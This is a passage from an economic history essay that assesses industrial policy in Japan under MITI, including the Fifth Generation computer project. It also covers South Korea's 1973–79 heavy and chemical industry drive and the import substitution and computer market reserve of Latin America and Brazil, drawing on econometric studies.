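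Johnson's evidence is mostly a history of the ministry, its officials and its laws, which cannot show whether the ministry's help made the favoured industries do better. Beason and Weinstein tested this on thirteen mining and manufacturing sectors in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (1993; journal version 1996). They measured support through JDB loans, subsidies, tax relief and trade protection. For each type of support, they compared what a sector received with the average across sectors that year, because help given equally to every sector does not draw workers and capital into any particular one. They then checked whether sectors grew faster one and five years after receiving more support.

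Beason and Weinstein found that a disproportionate share of support went to slow-growing sectors and to those without economies of scale. Mining ranked near the top for loans and subsidies, while textiles and processed food benefited most from trade protection. Capital and labour did move into favoured industries, but they found no sign that productivity rose as a result. Their results are more consistent with a government protecting politically influential industries than with one picking winners.

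Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, applied Beason and Weinstein's method to 1992–1998 and again found no robust link between support and growth. Tax relief appeared to help when he left out mining, but he traced this to tax records that lump fast-growing and slow-growing machinery makers together. The study adds little about the miracle years, because MITI had largely given up targeting industries by the period it covers. It is also not an independent check, since Pinkovskiy was an undergraduate who settled his definitions with Weinstein.

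Kiyota and Okazaki object that the loans and subsidies had purposes other than picking winners. In the 1950s and 1960s, much of the JDB's lending went to mining, transport and electricity, to ease the decline of old industries and build infrastructure. They argue that this lending should not be counted as a failed attempt to pick winners, because MITI used technology licences to support growing industries. Beason and Weinstein's four measures do not include those licences.

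In their own study of the licences, they give MITI only modest credit. They followed up to 1,150 companies listed in Tokyo, which acquired 1,702 foreign technologies between 1957 and 1970. Before 1961, large firms and those that had already imported technology were more likely to get a licence, but more productive firms were not. Licensed firms then invested faster and raised their output per worker faster than others. Their total factor productivity did not grow faster, and their other advantages disappeared after the rules were relaxed. This suggests that part of the benefit came from having technology that competitors could not buy. Licensing also held firms back as a group, since acquisitions more than doubled from 136 in 1962 to 291 in 1963, after the first relaxation.

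The statistics may also miss benefits to other industries. If cheap loans lead to better steel, the gain may show up in the productivity of shipyards and car plants. Nintil's *MITI and Japanese industrial policy, a bibliographical summary* quotes a passage noting the economist Ha-Joon Chang's warning that such effects are difficult to quantify. They are a good reason not to treat Beason and Weinstein's result as final, but unmeasured benefits are not evidence that the policy worked.

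Okazaki offers more favourable evidence about declining industries. A 1983 law let 26 depressed industries scrap equipment under plans that MITI approved, with loans, tax relief and exemption from antitrust law. He used difference-in-differences to compare them with 94 other industries from 1980 to 1986. Relative to those others, profitability rose by 3.4 percentage points and total factor productivity growth by about 10 points a year. The second figure is too large to credit to the law alone. MITI chose these industries because they were in a slump, and output per machine rises quickly when a slump ends or when firms scrap idle machines. Permission to cooperate may also have raised profits at customers' expense. The results first appeared in a volume of the official history of MITI's policies, which Okazaki edited.

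### Transistors, steel and cars

In an Econlib encyclopedia article, the economist David Henderson tells the two stories that critics of MITI like best. In one, the ministry refused for two years to let the small company that became Sony buy the rights to make transistors before giving in. In the other, MITI tried to force the carmakers to merge into a few firms, but they ignored it and became world leaders.

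The story that MITI delayed Sony's transistor licence is roughly true. Sony's co-founder Masaru Ibuka learned on a trip to the United States in 1952 that Bell Labs was licensing the transistor, and he went to MITI about it when he returned, according to an article in EEJournal. Western Electric, which owned the patent, granted the licence in 1953, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Release in Japan of the first commercial germanium transistors*. By early 1954 Sony's chief scientist, Kazuo Iwama, was touring American factories. *Technology Transfer as a Dialogical Process Crossing the Pacific Ocean* (Otani, 2017) shows how his letters home guided experiments in Tokyo, and how he used the results to decide what to look for next. The delay therefore lasted up to two years from Ibuka's first enquiry, but probably only months once there was a contract to approve.

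The delay in Sony's licence may still have mattered. Sony began selling transistor radios in 1955, less than a year after an American company sold the world's first. Kobe Kogyo, an older Japanese firm, was already making transistors in January 1954. This fits Kiyota and Okazaki's finding that the licensing system favoured firms that had imported technology before. Sony eventually got its licence, but its case does not show how many similar firms gave up.

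Steel is the best case for the ministry. In 1949 more than half of Japan's rolling capacity had been built before war with China began in 1937. MITI arranged JDB loans for modern strip mills, which roll sheet steel continuously, and released the foreign currency to import them. Steel became a major export, and by the 1960s American producers were complaining about it. But a study by the economist Hideki Yamawaki, cited by Hatase and Matsubayashi, found that firms' own plans dominated investment. Steel was also only one of the industries the JDB backed, and not all of them did as well. In the mid-1950s steel, electricity, shipping and coal together received 83% of JDB lending, and in 1955 the government set up a corporation to buy inefficient coal mines and close them.

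MITI tried to reorganise the car industry and mostly failed. In 1955 a newspaper published the ministry's tentative plan for a "people's car", which a single company would build for about $416. The industry's engineers reported that nobody could make the car at that price, and the five leading firms agreed to oppose the plan. In 1961 the ministry proposed sorting carmakers into three groups, for mass-market cars, special models and minicars, with two or three firms in each. Honda made only motorcycles at the time and would have been shut out.

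Honda's *The Road to Producing Automobiles* describes how the company rushed to start making cars before parliament could pass a bill to limit the number of carmakers. Its engineers had four and a half months to build prototypes. Managers replaced the planned 360 cc sports car with a 500 cc model so that, together with a 360 cc truck, it would qualify Honda for two of the groups. Soichiro Honda, the founder, later said, "The government couldn't tell me what to do." Banks, the antitrust commission and the main business federation also opposed the bill, which parliament never passed.

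The ministry's one success in merging carmakers came in 1966, when Nissan absorbed Prince. Prince was short of money, and Toyota had already turned it down, according to Toyota's *Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital*. Attempts to combine Mitsubishi, Isuzu and Fuji Heavy Industries, the maker of Subaru, failed.

Henderson's version leaves out how much protection the same carmakers enjoyed. Ford and General Motors had dominated the Japanese market before the war. After it, MITI restricted imports, kept American companies from building cars in Japan and required firms that assembled foreign models to make 90% of the parts in Japan within five years. According to Toyota's *Liberalization of Car Imports*, foreign cars had less than 3% of the market in the 1964 financial year, although the government had just loosened the quotas. Tariffs still protected the industry when the government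 lifted the quotas in October 1965. The car industry is therefore good evidence against letting officials decide how many firms an industry should have, but poor evidence that Japanese carmakers did not need the state.

### The chip project of 1976 to 1979

In the 1970s MITI turned to technologies closer to the frontier. Japanese computer makers expected IBM to build its next machines with very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts hundreds of thousands of transistors on one chip. In 1976 the ministry brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba in a four-year project to match IBM. The project cost about ¥70 billion, of which the government paid roughly two-fifths.

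About a hundred researchers from the rival firms worked in one laboratory on problems that all the companies shared, such as drawing finer patterns and growing purer silicon. Each company designed its own chips, and most of the money went to the companies' own laboratories. By the early 1980s Japanese firms were selling most of the world's 64-kilobit memory chips.

Americans became alarmed before the project ended. Congress held hearings on chips and Japanese trade in 1978 and 1979, when "a new and vicious trade war with Japan seemed imminent", according to a report printed for the U.S. Congress.

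The firms reached their aim, but it is hard to tell how much the project contributed. They were already competing fiercely in memory chips and paid most of the cost themselves. Cooperation probably kept the five firms from solving the same manufacturing problems separately. The target also made the project easier to manage than most research, because everyone agreed that a better memory chip held more data at a lower cost, and the firms could tell from IBM's plans roughly how far they had to go.

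### The Fifth Generation project

In 1979 MITI announced that "the century of catch-up modernization" was over and that Japan would have to create its own technology. Its most ambitious attempt began in 1982. Engineers counted four generations of computers, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and VLSI. The ministry proposed a fifth, which would reason with knowledge instead of mainly doing arithmetic. It set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), whose staff came mostly from the computer companies. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, over ten years and employed around a hundred young engineers.

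The planners hoped for machines that could use expert knowledge and handle ordinary language. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987), written by the project's director, names high-quality translation as a typical application. Britain and the United States started large computing programmes in 1983, partly in response to the plan.

ICOT committed itself early to logic programming. In an ordinary program, the programmer lists the steps the computer must carry out. In a logic program, the programmer states facts and rules, then asks a question:

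1. A fact: Aiko is the parent of Ben.
2. A fact: Ben is the parent of Chie.
3. A rule: X is the grandparent of Z if X is the parent of some Y, and Y is the parent of Z.
4. A question: who is the grandparent of Chie?

The computer looks for a Y who is Chie's parent, finds Ben, then looks for Ben's parent and answers Aiko. Each step is a logical inference. Real problems have thousands of rules and many possible chains of inference, which a machine with many processors could in principle explore at the same time. ICOT's planners therefore expected logic and parallel hardware to suit each other, and aimed for at least 100 million inferences a second.

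ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* divides the work into three stages. Engineers first built machines that made one inference at a time, then moved to many processors, and finally wrote software and looked for applications. MITI based each stage's budget on the results of the previous one.

ICOT had to compromise when it moved to many processors. When a program explores several alternatives at once, each needs its own version of the data, which is awkward to manage across hundreds of processors. ICOT's main language, KL1, grew out of work by ICOT researcher Kazunori Ueda. A KL1 program commits to one applicable rule and never goes back to try the others. This made parallel programs much easier to run, but programmers had to rebuild the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for artificial intelligence. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint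 Programming and Concurrency*, describes the technical goal as parallel inference, which is much narrower than the thinking computers outsiders expected.

By 1992 ICOT had working parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system for them, and trial programs for legal reasoning and genetic data. Its theorem prover later settled some open questions in algebra. ICOT called the system the most powerful symbol processor in the world and reported that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. That comparison shows little about how the machines performed against other computers. Even so, the speed-ups were respectable, because a thousand processors can make a program at most 91 times faster if just 1% of it has to run one step at a time.

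The companies did not turn the machines into successful products. Some foreign researchers who had shared ICOT's faith in logic programming said in 1992 that the project had less international influence than they had hoped. MITI released the software free of charge, and in a short follow-up project the engineers adapted KL1 to run on ordinary computers.

### Why ordinary computers won

Special hardware has to outrun a moving target. Suppose a custom machine runs logic programs ten times as fast as an ordinary processor of the same age, and ordinary processors improve by 50% a year, roughly their pace from the mid-1980s. The advantage disappears in

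ln 10 / ln 1.5 ≈ 5.7 years

Makers of ordinary chips can spread the cost of the next design over millions of customers, but ICOT had almost none. Its engineers would have needed a new generation of hardware every few years to stay ahead. Private American firms made the same mistake by selling computers specialised for the AI language Lisp. They collapsed in the late 1980s, when cheaper workstations caught up with their machines.

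The problem with the software was more serious. People had to write down the knowledge that a logic program used, rule by rule, and much of what a translator or a doctor knows is hard to put into rules. Machine translation eventually improved through programs that learned from large numbers of translated texts. Most of today's AI consists of neural networks, which depend on enormous amounts of arithmetic, a kind of computing that ICOT regarded as conventional and outdated. These networks run on highly parallel chips that companies first developed for video games. ICOT's planners were right that AI would need parallel machines and that demand for it would grow, but they expected those machines to run logic programs rather than neural networks.

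In steel and memory chips, officials could measure progress against foreign firms. For the Fifth Generation project, they had to choose a theory of intelligence, and they had no existing machine to test it against. Stage reviews could check whether ICOT was building its machines on schedule, but they were poorly suited to showing that another approach would have been better.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, generalises from such cases. He argues that central coordination works well for adopting known technology, while work at the frontier benefits from many independent experiments. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, mainly because their firms had refined Western products and methods. In the 1990s the same close ties between companies shut out newcomers, and Japan fell behind in software. The pattern is convincing,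 but Frey's short account leaves out Japan's banking crisis in that decade. The US government also funded frontier research, and its defence research agency paid for much of the early work on AI and computer networks, including some expensive failures. The United States had an advantage because its universities and companies were also pursuing many other ideas, so a single failure did less harm.

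### What MITI achieved

Japan achieved MITI's central aim of catching up, but most of the growth would probably have happened anyway. The best-known breakdown of that growth, by Edward Denison and William Chung and summarised by Henderson, covers 1953 to 1971, when national income grew by 8.77% a year. More capital accounts for 2.10 points of this and advances in knowledge for 1.97. If MITI was responsible for a tenth of both, which would be generous given how little productivity gain the studies have found, it added 0.4 points a year. That would have made national income about 7% higher by 1971, in a period when it more than quadrupled. Low taxes and very high private saving help explain much of the rest.

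The policy mainly hurt Japanese consumers, who paid more for protected goods, and firms like Sony that had to wait for permission. The Fifth Generation project cost taxpayers little by comparison, and it trained a group of researchers in parallel computing. MITI corrected its mistakes better than Soviet planners did, partly because its power was limited. Firms and parliament could block its plans, and foreign governments and the International Monetary Fund pressed it to give up import controls. MITI also ended the Fifth Generation close to schedule, and its next large computing programme included neural networks.

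In 1987 the government replaced the law for depressed industries with one that helped individual firms and regions. MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry in 2001 and began to promote clusters of innovative companies, modelled on Silicon Valley. Since 2021 the ministry has returned to backing a particular industry, with large subsidies for chip factories. It has supported Taiwan's TSMC, which built a plant in Kumamoto, and Rapidus, a new Japanese company that is developing advanced chips with IBM technology. Both projects rely on foreign know-how, as the steel programme did in the 1950s.

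## South Korea's heavy industry drive and its long-run effects

In January 1973 South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, announced a drive to build heavy and chemical industries. The planners modeled it on Japan under MITI and borrowed parts of a Japanese economic plan for 1958 to 1968. Park, a general who had seized power in 1961, wanted annual exports of $10 billion by the early 1980s, more than half of them from heavy industry. The drive lasted less than seven years. Economists can study it closely because factory surveys and the firms' original loan contracts survive.

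### Steel for an arms industry

Park acted mainly out of fear. In 1969 President Nixon told America's Asian allies that they would have to supply most of the soldiers for their own defence, and by 1971 he had withdrawn 20,000 troops from South Korea, a third of the American force there. North Korea had sent 31 commandos to kill Park in 1968, and in 1972 it spent about twice as much on its military as the South.

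South Korea had no arms industry, and its early attempts to make weapons failed partly because the materials were poor. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) describes how planners concluded that the country's factories could not make advanced weapons but could make the metals and components that go into them, and that exports could support plants large enough to be efficient. The planners chose six sectors, which were steel, nonferrous metals such as copper and aluminium, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

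Foreign lenders had already turned down smaller schemes of this kind. In 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked a planned steelworks, and the World Bank concluded that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make that good cheaply relative to the other things it makes. The Bank was right about Korea in 1969, but the government built the works at Pohang anyway, with Japanese money and engineers, and the works later became one of the world's cheapest steel producers. Construction began in 1970, before the drive, so the drive was not the only cause of this success.

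### How the state directed money

Before 1973 exporters in almost any industry received the same incentives. The drive replaced this neutral policy with one that favoured particular sectors and places:

- Domestic loans. Half of all domestic credit consisted of "policy loans", which cost about 5 percentage points less than benchmark loans and gave firms longer to repay.
- Foreign loans. Firms needed official approval to borrow abroad, and the state then guaranteed the debt.
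- Tax relief. A firm in a key industry could choose a five-year tax holiday, a credit worth 8% of its spending on machinery, or a special allowance for depreciation.
- Imports. Heavy industry paid little or no duty on foreign inputs. Lane found no large rise in protection against competing products.
- Sites. The government built industrial complexes in the southeast, each specialising in one of the target sectors.

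The foreign loans were especially valuable because their interest rate averaged 9% a year in dollars, or about 1% after American inflation. Many Korean firms had to borrow on the informal market, where interest was 30 to 40% at a time when inflation was about 14.5%. Between 1973 and 1979 the state approved 369 foreign loan contracts for manufacturers, equal to 17% of the country's 1972 GDP.

The state could ration credit because it had nationalised the banks in 1961. The drive therefore relieved a credit shortage that the government's own controls had helped create.

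### Exports as a condition of support

The American economist Alice Amsden made the best-known case that this support worked because it came with conditions. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), she argued that many poor countries subsidised their firms, but South Korea demanded performance in return, usually exports. Firms that missed their export targets lost preferential treatment, according to *Engineering Economy* (2026), and most countries that sheltered their industries from imports never imposed this condition.

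An export target gives officials information that Soviet planners lacked. Suppose two makers of steel pipe receive the same cheap loan and both report excellent progress. One sells a third of its pipe to American builders, while the other sells only to Korean customers who have little choice. Even an official who knows nothing about pipe can see that the first firm deserves the next loan, because American builders have no reason to buy its pipe just to please a Korean ministry.

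The test is imperfect because a firm can sell abroad at a loss and recover the money from customers at home. Rivalry between Korean firms made those losses harder to recover. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) describes a "carrot-and-stick" system in which the government supported several large firms in the same market and kept them competing.

It is less clear how strictly officials applied the rule to heavy industry. Exports from the targeted industries grew by 39% a year during the drive, compared with 25% for other industries. But the firms that received subsidised foreign loans did not export significantly more than similar firms in the first decade. If officials had withdrawn loans from every heavy-industry firm that was slow to export, they would probably have abandoned some that later succeeded.

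### What happened to the targeted industries

Lane used difference-in-differences to compare targeted manufacturing industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1973. Afterwards, relative to the others, the targeted industries had:

- 128% more output
- 64% more workers
- 17% more value added per worker
- prices about 10% lower

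In a second dataset with broader industry categories, his estimates imply a gain in output of about 77%, so the size depends on how industries are grouped. In both datasets, the gap persisted after 1979.

Exports responded more slowly. Lane measured comparative advantage by dividing a product's share of Korea's exports by its share of world exports. A ratio above 1 counts as an advantage. Before 1973, the targeted products averaged 0.4 and Korea's other products 1.27. The drive raised a targeted product's chance of passing 1 by about 11 percentage points, but most of the improvement came after 1979. Heavy industry was supposed to supply half of Korea's exports by 1980 and had passed that mark by 1983.

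The drive also helped industries that bought from the targeted ones. Among industries outside the drive, Lane found that value added after 1973 was about 4.4% higher for each extra percentage point of output spent on targeted inputs. These buyers' prices also fell, although that trend may have started earlier. Suppliers to the targeted industries gained little, perhaps because steel and chemicals come early in the production chain.

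Lane has to assume that the targeted industries would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the rest. This is open to doubt, because planners chose sectors they thought were within reach, using Japan as a guide. Korea might eventually have followed Japan into steel and ships anyway. To test this, Lane compared Korea's heavy industries with the same industries abroad and found that Korea's were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage than those in countries at a similar level of development.

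The drive might also have slowed the comparison group by diverting credit from it, which would exaggerate the gap. Investment in the other industries kept rising, which suggests that any effect was modest, though investment might have risen faster without the drive.

### What the loans did for firms

*The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) matches foreign loan contracts from the national archives to company accounts up to 2010. About 9% of the firms in its data received such a loan during the drive. Simply comparing borrowers with other firms would mislead if officials had lent to firms they expected to do well.

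The drive favoured both certain sectors and certain places. Most loans went to heavy-industry firms in nine southeastern areas, probably chosen because they were far from North Korea, near a large port or politically loyal to Park, who was born in one of them. Choi and Levchenko therefore compared the gap in growth between heavy and light industry in those areas with the same gap elsewhere. They included only firms that existed before the drive, so that promising newcomers would not distort the result. The favoured firms had not been growing unusually fast from 1970 to 1973.

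Doubling a firm's credit raised its total sales growth by 5.5 percentage points over the drive and its immediate aftermath, and by another 8.3 points, or 0.3 points a year, between the early 1980s and the late 2000s, long after the typical loan had been repaid. At first the loans made firms larger without raising their total factor productivity, but productivity and exports improved later. The sample is small, and the comparison across sectors and places only just meets the usual statistical standard for identifying the effect of the loans.

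Choi and Levchenko explain the delay by learning by doing, the fall in costs or rise in quality that comes from accumulated production. A firm that expands today makes mistakes, fixes them and becomes more productive tomorrow. A firm that cannot borrow cannot expand, and so never learns. They estimate the strength of learning, ξ, as

ξ = (1/σ) × (long-run effect of credit / short-run effect of credit)

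where σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. The ratio of the two effects is 1.43. With σ = 3, ξ is 0.48, so a firm that doubles its output in the first decade is 2^0.48 = 1.39 times as productive afterwards. If σ were 5, ξ would be only 0.29 and the gain 22%. When customers switch easily, a small improvement in productivity is enough to explain a large rise in sales.

In a model of the whole economy that incorporates this result, removing the loans lowers welfare, measured by consumption, by 3.9% if the gains from learning are permanent and by 2.6% if they last only ten years. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the loss could be anywhere from 0 to 8%.

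The headline figure adds a 1% loss of consumption in the first decade without the drive to later losses, weighted by how far away they are and how long they last. The weights imply that later consumption would be about 1.8% lower. That is about two months' growth at the 1973 to 1979 rate of 10.3% a year. By this estimate, the drive was beneficial but explains very little of South Korea's rise from poverty.

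The estimate has also changed a good deal between drafts. NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021) reported gains of 22 to 31%, based on the paper's first draft. The current version leaves out learning between firms because the evidence on it was less stable. Including it makes the gain considerably larger. Choi and Shim's *Industrialization and the Big Push* (2026) does find local spillovers from subsidies for foreign technology in the 1970s. Firms were more likely to adopt modern technology when others nearby had already done so, which is a reason to think that a temporary subsidy can have lasting effects.

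### Better plants, worse allocation

Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, used factory surveys from 1967 to 1987. They compared targeted industries in the three provinces that had new industrial complexes against other industries in other provinces. Output, employment and capital all grew much faster in the targeted group. Total factor productivity also rose faster at the typical targeted plant, but productivity for each industry and region as a whole did not.

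An invented example shows how this can happen. Two plants make the same product, and the state doubles the inputs available to them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weak plant: output per unit of input | 10 | 12 |
| Weak plant: units of input | 20 | 100 |
| Strong plant: output per unit of input | 20 | 24 |
| Strong plant: units of input | 80 | 100 |
| Total output | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Output per unit of input, both plants | 18 | 18 |

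Both plants have become 20% more productive and output has doubled, but average productivity has not changed because most of the new inputs went to the less productive plant. If inputs had been divided between the plants as before, the average would have risen to 21.6.

Economists call this misallocation: capital or labour placed where it produces less than it would elsewhere. Kim and colleagues detected it from revenue productivity, the value of a plant's sales per unit of combined inputs. If money moved freely, it would flow to plants with high revenue productivity until they had expanded enough to bring their prices down, and the differences would disappear. A wide spread therefore suggests that something is keeping capital and labour in the wrong plants. In their model

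log TFP = (a term for the plants' own productivity) − (σ/2) × variance of log revenue productivity

where TFP is the total factor productivity of the whole industry in that region. They set σ at 3, so a rise of 0.1 in the variance lowers productivity by about 14%. From 1968 to 1980 the variance rose by 34% in the targeted group and fell by 24% elsewhere. If misallocation had not worsened relative to other industries, the targeted group would have been about 40% more productive in 1980.

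The top tenth of plants in the targeted group produced 65% of its value added in 1968 and 93% in 1978, while the top tenth's share elsewhere stayed around 82%. Most of the spread in revenue productivity came from plants that had opened during the drive. Some of these may have been built for future demand, so they would look wasteful in a slump even if building them was not a mistake. But misallocation was still worse after the drive than before it, so bad timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Data on plants' capital are missing from 1969 to 1977, so nobody can check whether productivity in the two groups was moving in parallel just before the drive.

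### How the results fit together

The findings appear to conflict mostly because the researchers asked different questions. Lane measured output and output per worker, which can rise simply because a factory has more machines. Kim and colleagues accounted for the extra machines and found no gain for the group. Choi and Levchenko followed the borrowers for decades, while the plant records end in 1987, only eight years after the drive ended.

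The remaining disagreement is over the total factor productivity of whole industries after 1979, where Lane finds small gains and Kim and colleagues find none. Kim and colleagues left out chemicals, oil refining and cement, which had received serious support before 1973, and compared industries by region, so the two studies did not cover quite the same group.

The counterfactuals also differ. Choi and Levchenko model a South Korea without subsidised foreign loans, where firms are still short of credit. Kim and colleagues' 40% figure comes from comparing the drive with a better-run version of it, so it does not show that the country would have been better off without the drive. Choi and Levchenko's model accounts for favoured firms taking business from others but omits cheap domestic loans and transfers within business groups, so it probably understates misallocation.

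None of them tests the most obvious alternative, keeping export incentives neutral and freeing the banks to lend to whoever could repay. If much of the gain came from giving firms credit, a better banking system might have achieved it without officials choosing the borrowers.

### Judging the drive in 1980

An economist evaluating the drive in 1980 would have seen its costs and few of its benefits:

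| | By about 1980 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Output of targeted industries | Far ahead of others | Still ahead in 1986 |
| Productivity of subsidised firms | No clear gain | Higher by 2010 |
| Exports of subsidised firms | No clear gain | Higher by 2010 |
| Misallocation among targeted plants | Much worse than in 1968 | Better, but still worse than in 1968 |

The economy shrank in 1980 after two decades of growth, and prices rose by more than a quarter. Foreign debt had reached about $27 billion. The government had devalued the won in January, so firms with dollar debts owed about 20% more in won. In 1981 the central bank set up a special fund to rescue some of the firms that had borrowed under the drive.

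The drive was only partly to blame. Oil prices had doubled in 1979, the rice harvest failed in 1980, and the country was in political turmoil. Even a perfect evaluation at the time would have missed most of the gain, because about three-quarters of the benefit in Choi and Levchenko's central estimate arrives after the first decade, and the remaining quarter, a 1% gain, would have been invisible in a recession.

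The fourth test, that officials stop supporting losers, is hard to apply here because in 1980 a future winner could look much like a loser. Hyundai's car business relied for years on money from the group's construction company and first exported to the United States in 1986. Patience was right in that case, but any failing firm can ask for it.

Officials began postponing some projects in April 1979, and the drive ended after the head of Park's intelligence service assassinated him that October. The next government removed the special interest rates and tax breaks, sold its shares in banks and forced some firms with excess capacity to merge.

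### The chaebol

The main beneficiaries were the chaebol, conglomerates owned and run by their founding families, such as Hyundai and Samsung. They resembled the business groups of prewar Japan, but the government did not let them own banks, so they depended on the state for credit. This gave officials power over them and gave well-connected owners an advantage. Park favoured Hyundai's founder, Chung Ju-yung, with contracts for roads, bridges and dams, and Hyundai used its construction profits to enter new industries.

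*Superstars or Supervillains?* (Choi, Levchenko and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the dominance of large firms held South Korea back. It uses a model built from company accounts to estimate what would have happened if the three largest firms in each sector had performed only as well as the average firm. These firms' exceptional performance accounted for 20.8% of GDP in 2011 and 6.6% of welfare from 1972 to 2011. Most of their lead came from faster productivity growth, and little came from increasingly favourable treatment.

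This is good evidence that breaking up the leading firms would have been costly. It is weaker evidence for the drive, because it does not show how much of the firms' productivity came from state support. Samsung began its push into memory chips in 1983, after the government had cut back that support. The result is also consistent with the misallocation of the 1970s, since three firms per sector can do extremely well over forty years while many other large plants waste capital. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers limit their claim about the benefits of giant firms with the phrase "at least in their early years".

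The risks of concentration became clear in 1997. Several chaebol had borrowed many times their own capital, partly because lenders expected the state to rescue them. Their failures helped cause a financial crisis that forced South Korea to seek an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund, and more than a million people lost their jobs. State-backed borrowing began before the heavy industry drive, but the drive greatly enlarged the chaebol that relied on it.

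### The dictatorship and the bill

Park had prepared for the drive by making himself a dictator. In October 1972 he declared martial law, dissolved the National Assembly and introduced a constitution that let him rule indefinitely. The police jailed critics, and workers had almost no legal right to strike. Two months earlier, Park had cancelled every informal loan contract and capped interest on the replacements at 8%. This rescued indebted companies at the expense of their informal lenders, whose loans came to about 30% of domestic credit.

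Lane argues that the threat from North Korea kept lobbyists from diverting the programme, which may be one reason it did better than most such programmes. The same concentration of power also silenced critics. In August 1979 police stormed the opposition party's headquarters, where women from a bankrupt wig factory were protesting, and one of the workers died. In October large protests broke out in Busan and Masan, two of the areas the drive had favoured. General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army in a coup that December. In May 1980, four months before he became president, he sent troops against an uprising in Gwangju, and they killed well over a hundred civilians. The estimates of the programme's effect on welfare do not include the harm from this repression.

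South Korea reached most of the drive's stated aims. It passed $10 billion in exports in 1977, years ahead of schedule, and is now one of the world's larger arms exporters. It very probably developed heavy industry sooner than it would have otherwise, though the country had been growing fast before 1973 and most of that growth would have continued. The economic benefits probably exceeded the costs, but the best estimate of the gain is small enough that a modest error could erase it. The drive mainly hurt informal lenders, workers without the right to strike, and smaller firms that could not get credit.

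The imbalance between large and small firms has lasted. Atkinson and Kim (2025), in *South Korean Policy in the Trump and China Era*, describe a "dual economy" in which large exporting manufacturers have thrived while domestic services lag far behind. They want the government to help small firms grow and to raise productivity in services, where officials can rely much less on exports to judge which firms deserve support.

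## Why similar industrial policies failed in other countries

Between the 1930s and the 1980s, dozens of governments sheltered young industries with import controls, cheap credit and tax relief, much as Japan and South Korea did. Many ended up with factories that could not survive without help. These countries are the closest we have to a comparison group for Japan and South Korea. If Brazil used much the same tools as South Korea and got a worse result, the tools alone cannot explain South Korea's success.

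### Import substitution in Latin America

Under import substitution, a government restricts imports of a manufactured good so that domestic factories will make it instead. Latin American countries began doing this in the 1930s, when the Depression cut the price of their exports and they could no longer pay for foreign goods. After the Second World War, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who led the United Nations' economic commission for the region, gave a theoretical argument for the policy. He argued that raw materials tended to get cheaper relative to manufactures, so a country that exported coffee or copper would have to sell more every year to buy the same machine.

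Governments supported industry with tariffs, quotas and overvalued currencies. An overvalued currency lets a favoured factory import machines cheaply, but a coffee grower who earns $100 abroad gets less local money for it, so the policy in effect taxed the exports that paid for the machines. East Asian governments mostly avoided this, according to *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle* (Birdsall, 2025). Markets were also small. In the early 1960s, around twenty firms in Chile together assembled fewer than 10,000 cars a year, when one efficient plant could make well over 100,000.

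Latin America's output per head grew by about 2.7% a year from 1950 to 1980, and Brazil's economy grew by about 7% a year. Growth collapsed in 1982, when governments that had borrowed heavily abroad could not keep up with rising interest rates. By 1990 income per head was lower than it had been in 1980. Import substitution was only partly to blame, but it had left these countries with too few exports to earn the dollars they owed. South Korea also had large foreign debts in 1980, but it earned enough from exports to service them.

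### Brazil's protected computers

In 1977 Brazil's military government began reserving the market for small computers for Brazilian-owned firms. It wanted technological autonomy, meaning firms that could design computers as well as assemble them. The Informatics Law of October 1984 gave this "market reserve" a firm legal basis for eight years, according to Jeff Seward, who has written a history of the policy. The main rules were:

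- Foreign companies could neither sell microcomputers in Brazil nor make them there, though IBM and Burroughs could still make mainframes.
- Brazilian manufacturers had to buy parts from Brazilian suppliers.
- They could not license foreign technology if a local design existed.

According to Luzio and Greenstein's *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1993), Brazil's earlier import substitution had not shut out foreign companies so completely.

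Brazil's computer policy initially seemed to work. Legal production rose from about 1,500 microcomputers in 1981 to 183,000 in 1986, and the Brazilian economist Paulo Tigre called the policy successful in *Perspectivas da indústria brasileira de computadores* (1986). But production figures did not measure the computers' quality relative to their price.

Luzio and Greenstein collected 2,461 prices for 513 Brazilian computer models from a São Paulo newspaper between 1984 and 1992. To compare machines with different features, they estimated how much each feature added to the price. Doubling the memory, for instance, raised the price by about 28%. By their calculation, the average Brazilian computer of 1984 would have cost 53% of its Brazilian price in the United States.

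Overall, they conclude that a similar computer cost 70 to 100% more in Brazil, and that Brazilian machines offered the value for money that American ones had offered three to five years earlier. Their year-by-year figures vary more widely, and the gap had shrunk to 27% in 1988, though government control of the exchange rate distorts comparisons in some of these years. Brazilian firms improved quickly, but foreign firms improved at least as fast.

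To estimate what this cost buyers, Luzio and Greenstein used

loss = kS(1 + εk/2)

where S is spending on legal computers, k is the share by which prices would fall if imports were free, and ε measures how strongly sales respond to price. The first part, kS, is what buyers would have saved on the computers they bought anyway. The rest is the value of the extra computers they would have bought. In 1984 S was $126.5 million and k was 0.466. With ε at 1.5, an American estimate, the loss comes to about $80 million, or 63% of what buyers spent. The working paper puts the average for 1984 to 1988 at 33%, but Luzio and Greenstein's published version (1995) lowers the figure to nearly 20%, which is the safer one to use. Neither figure includes the harm to other industries, such as carmakers that needed computer-controlled machine tools.

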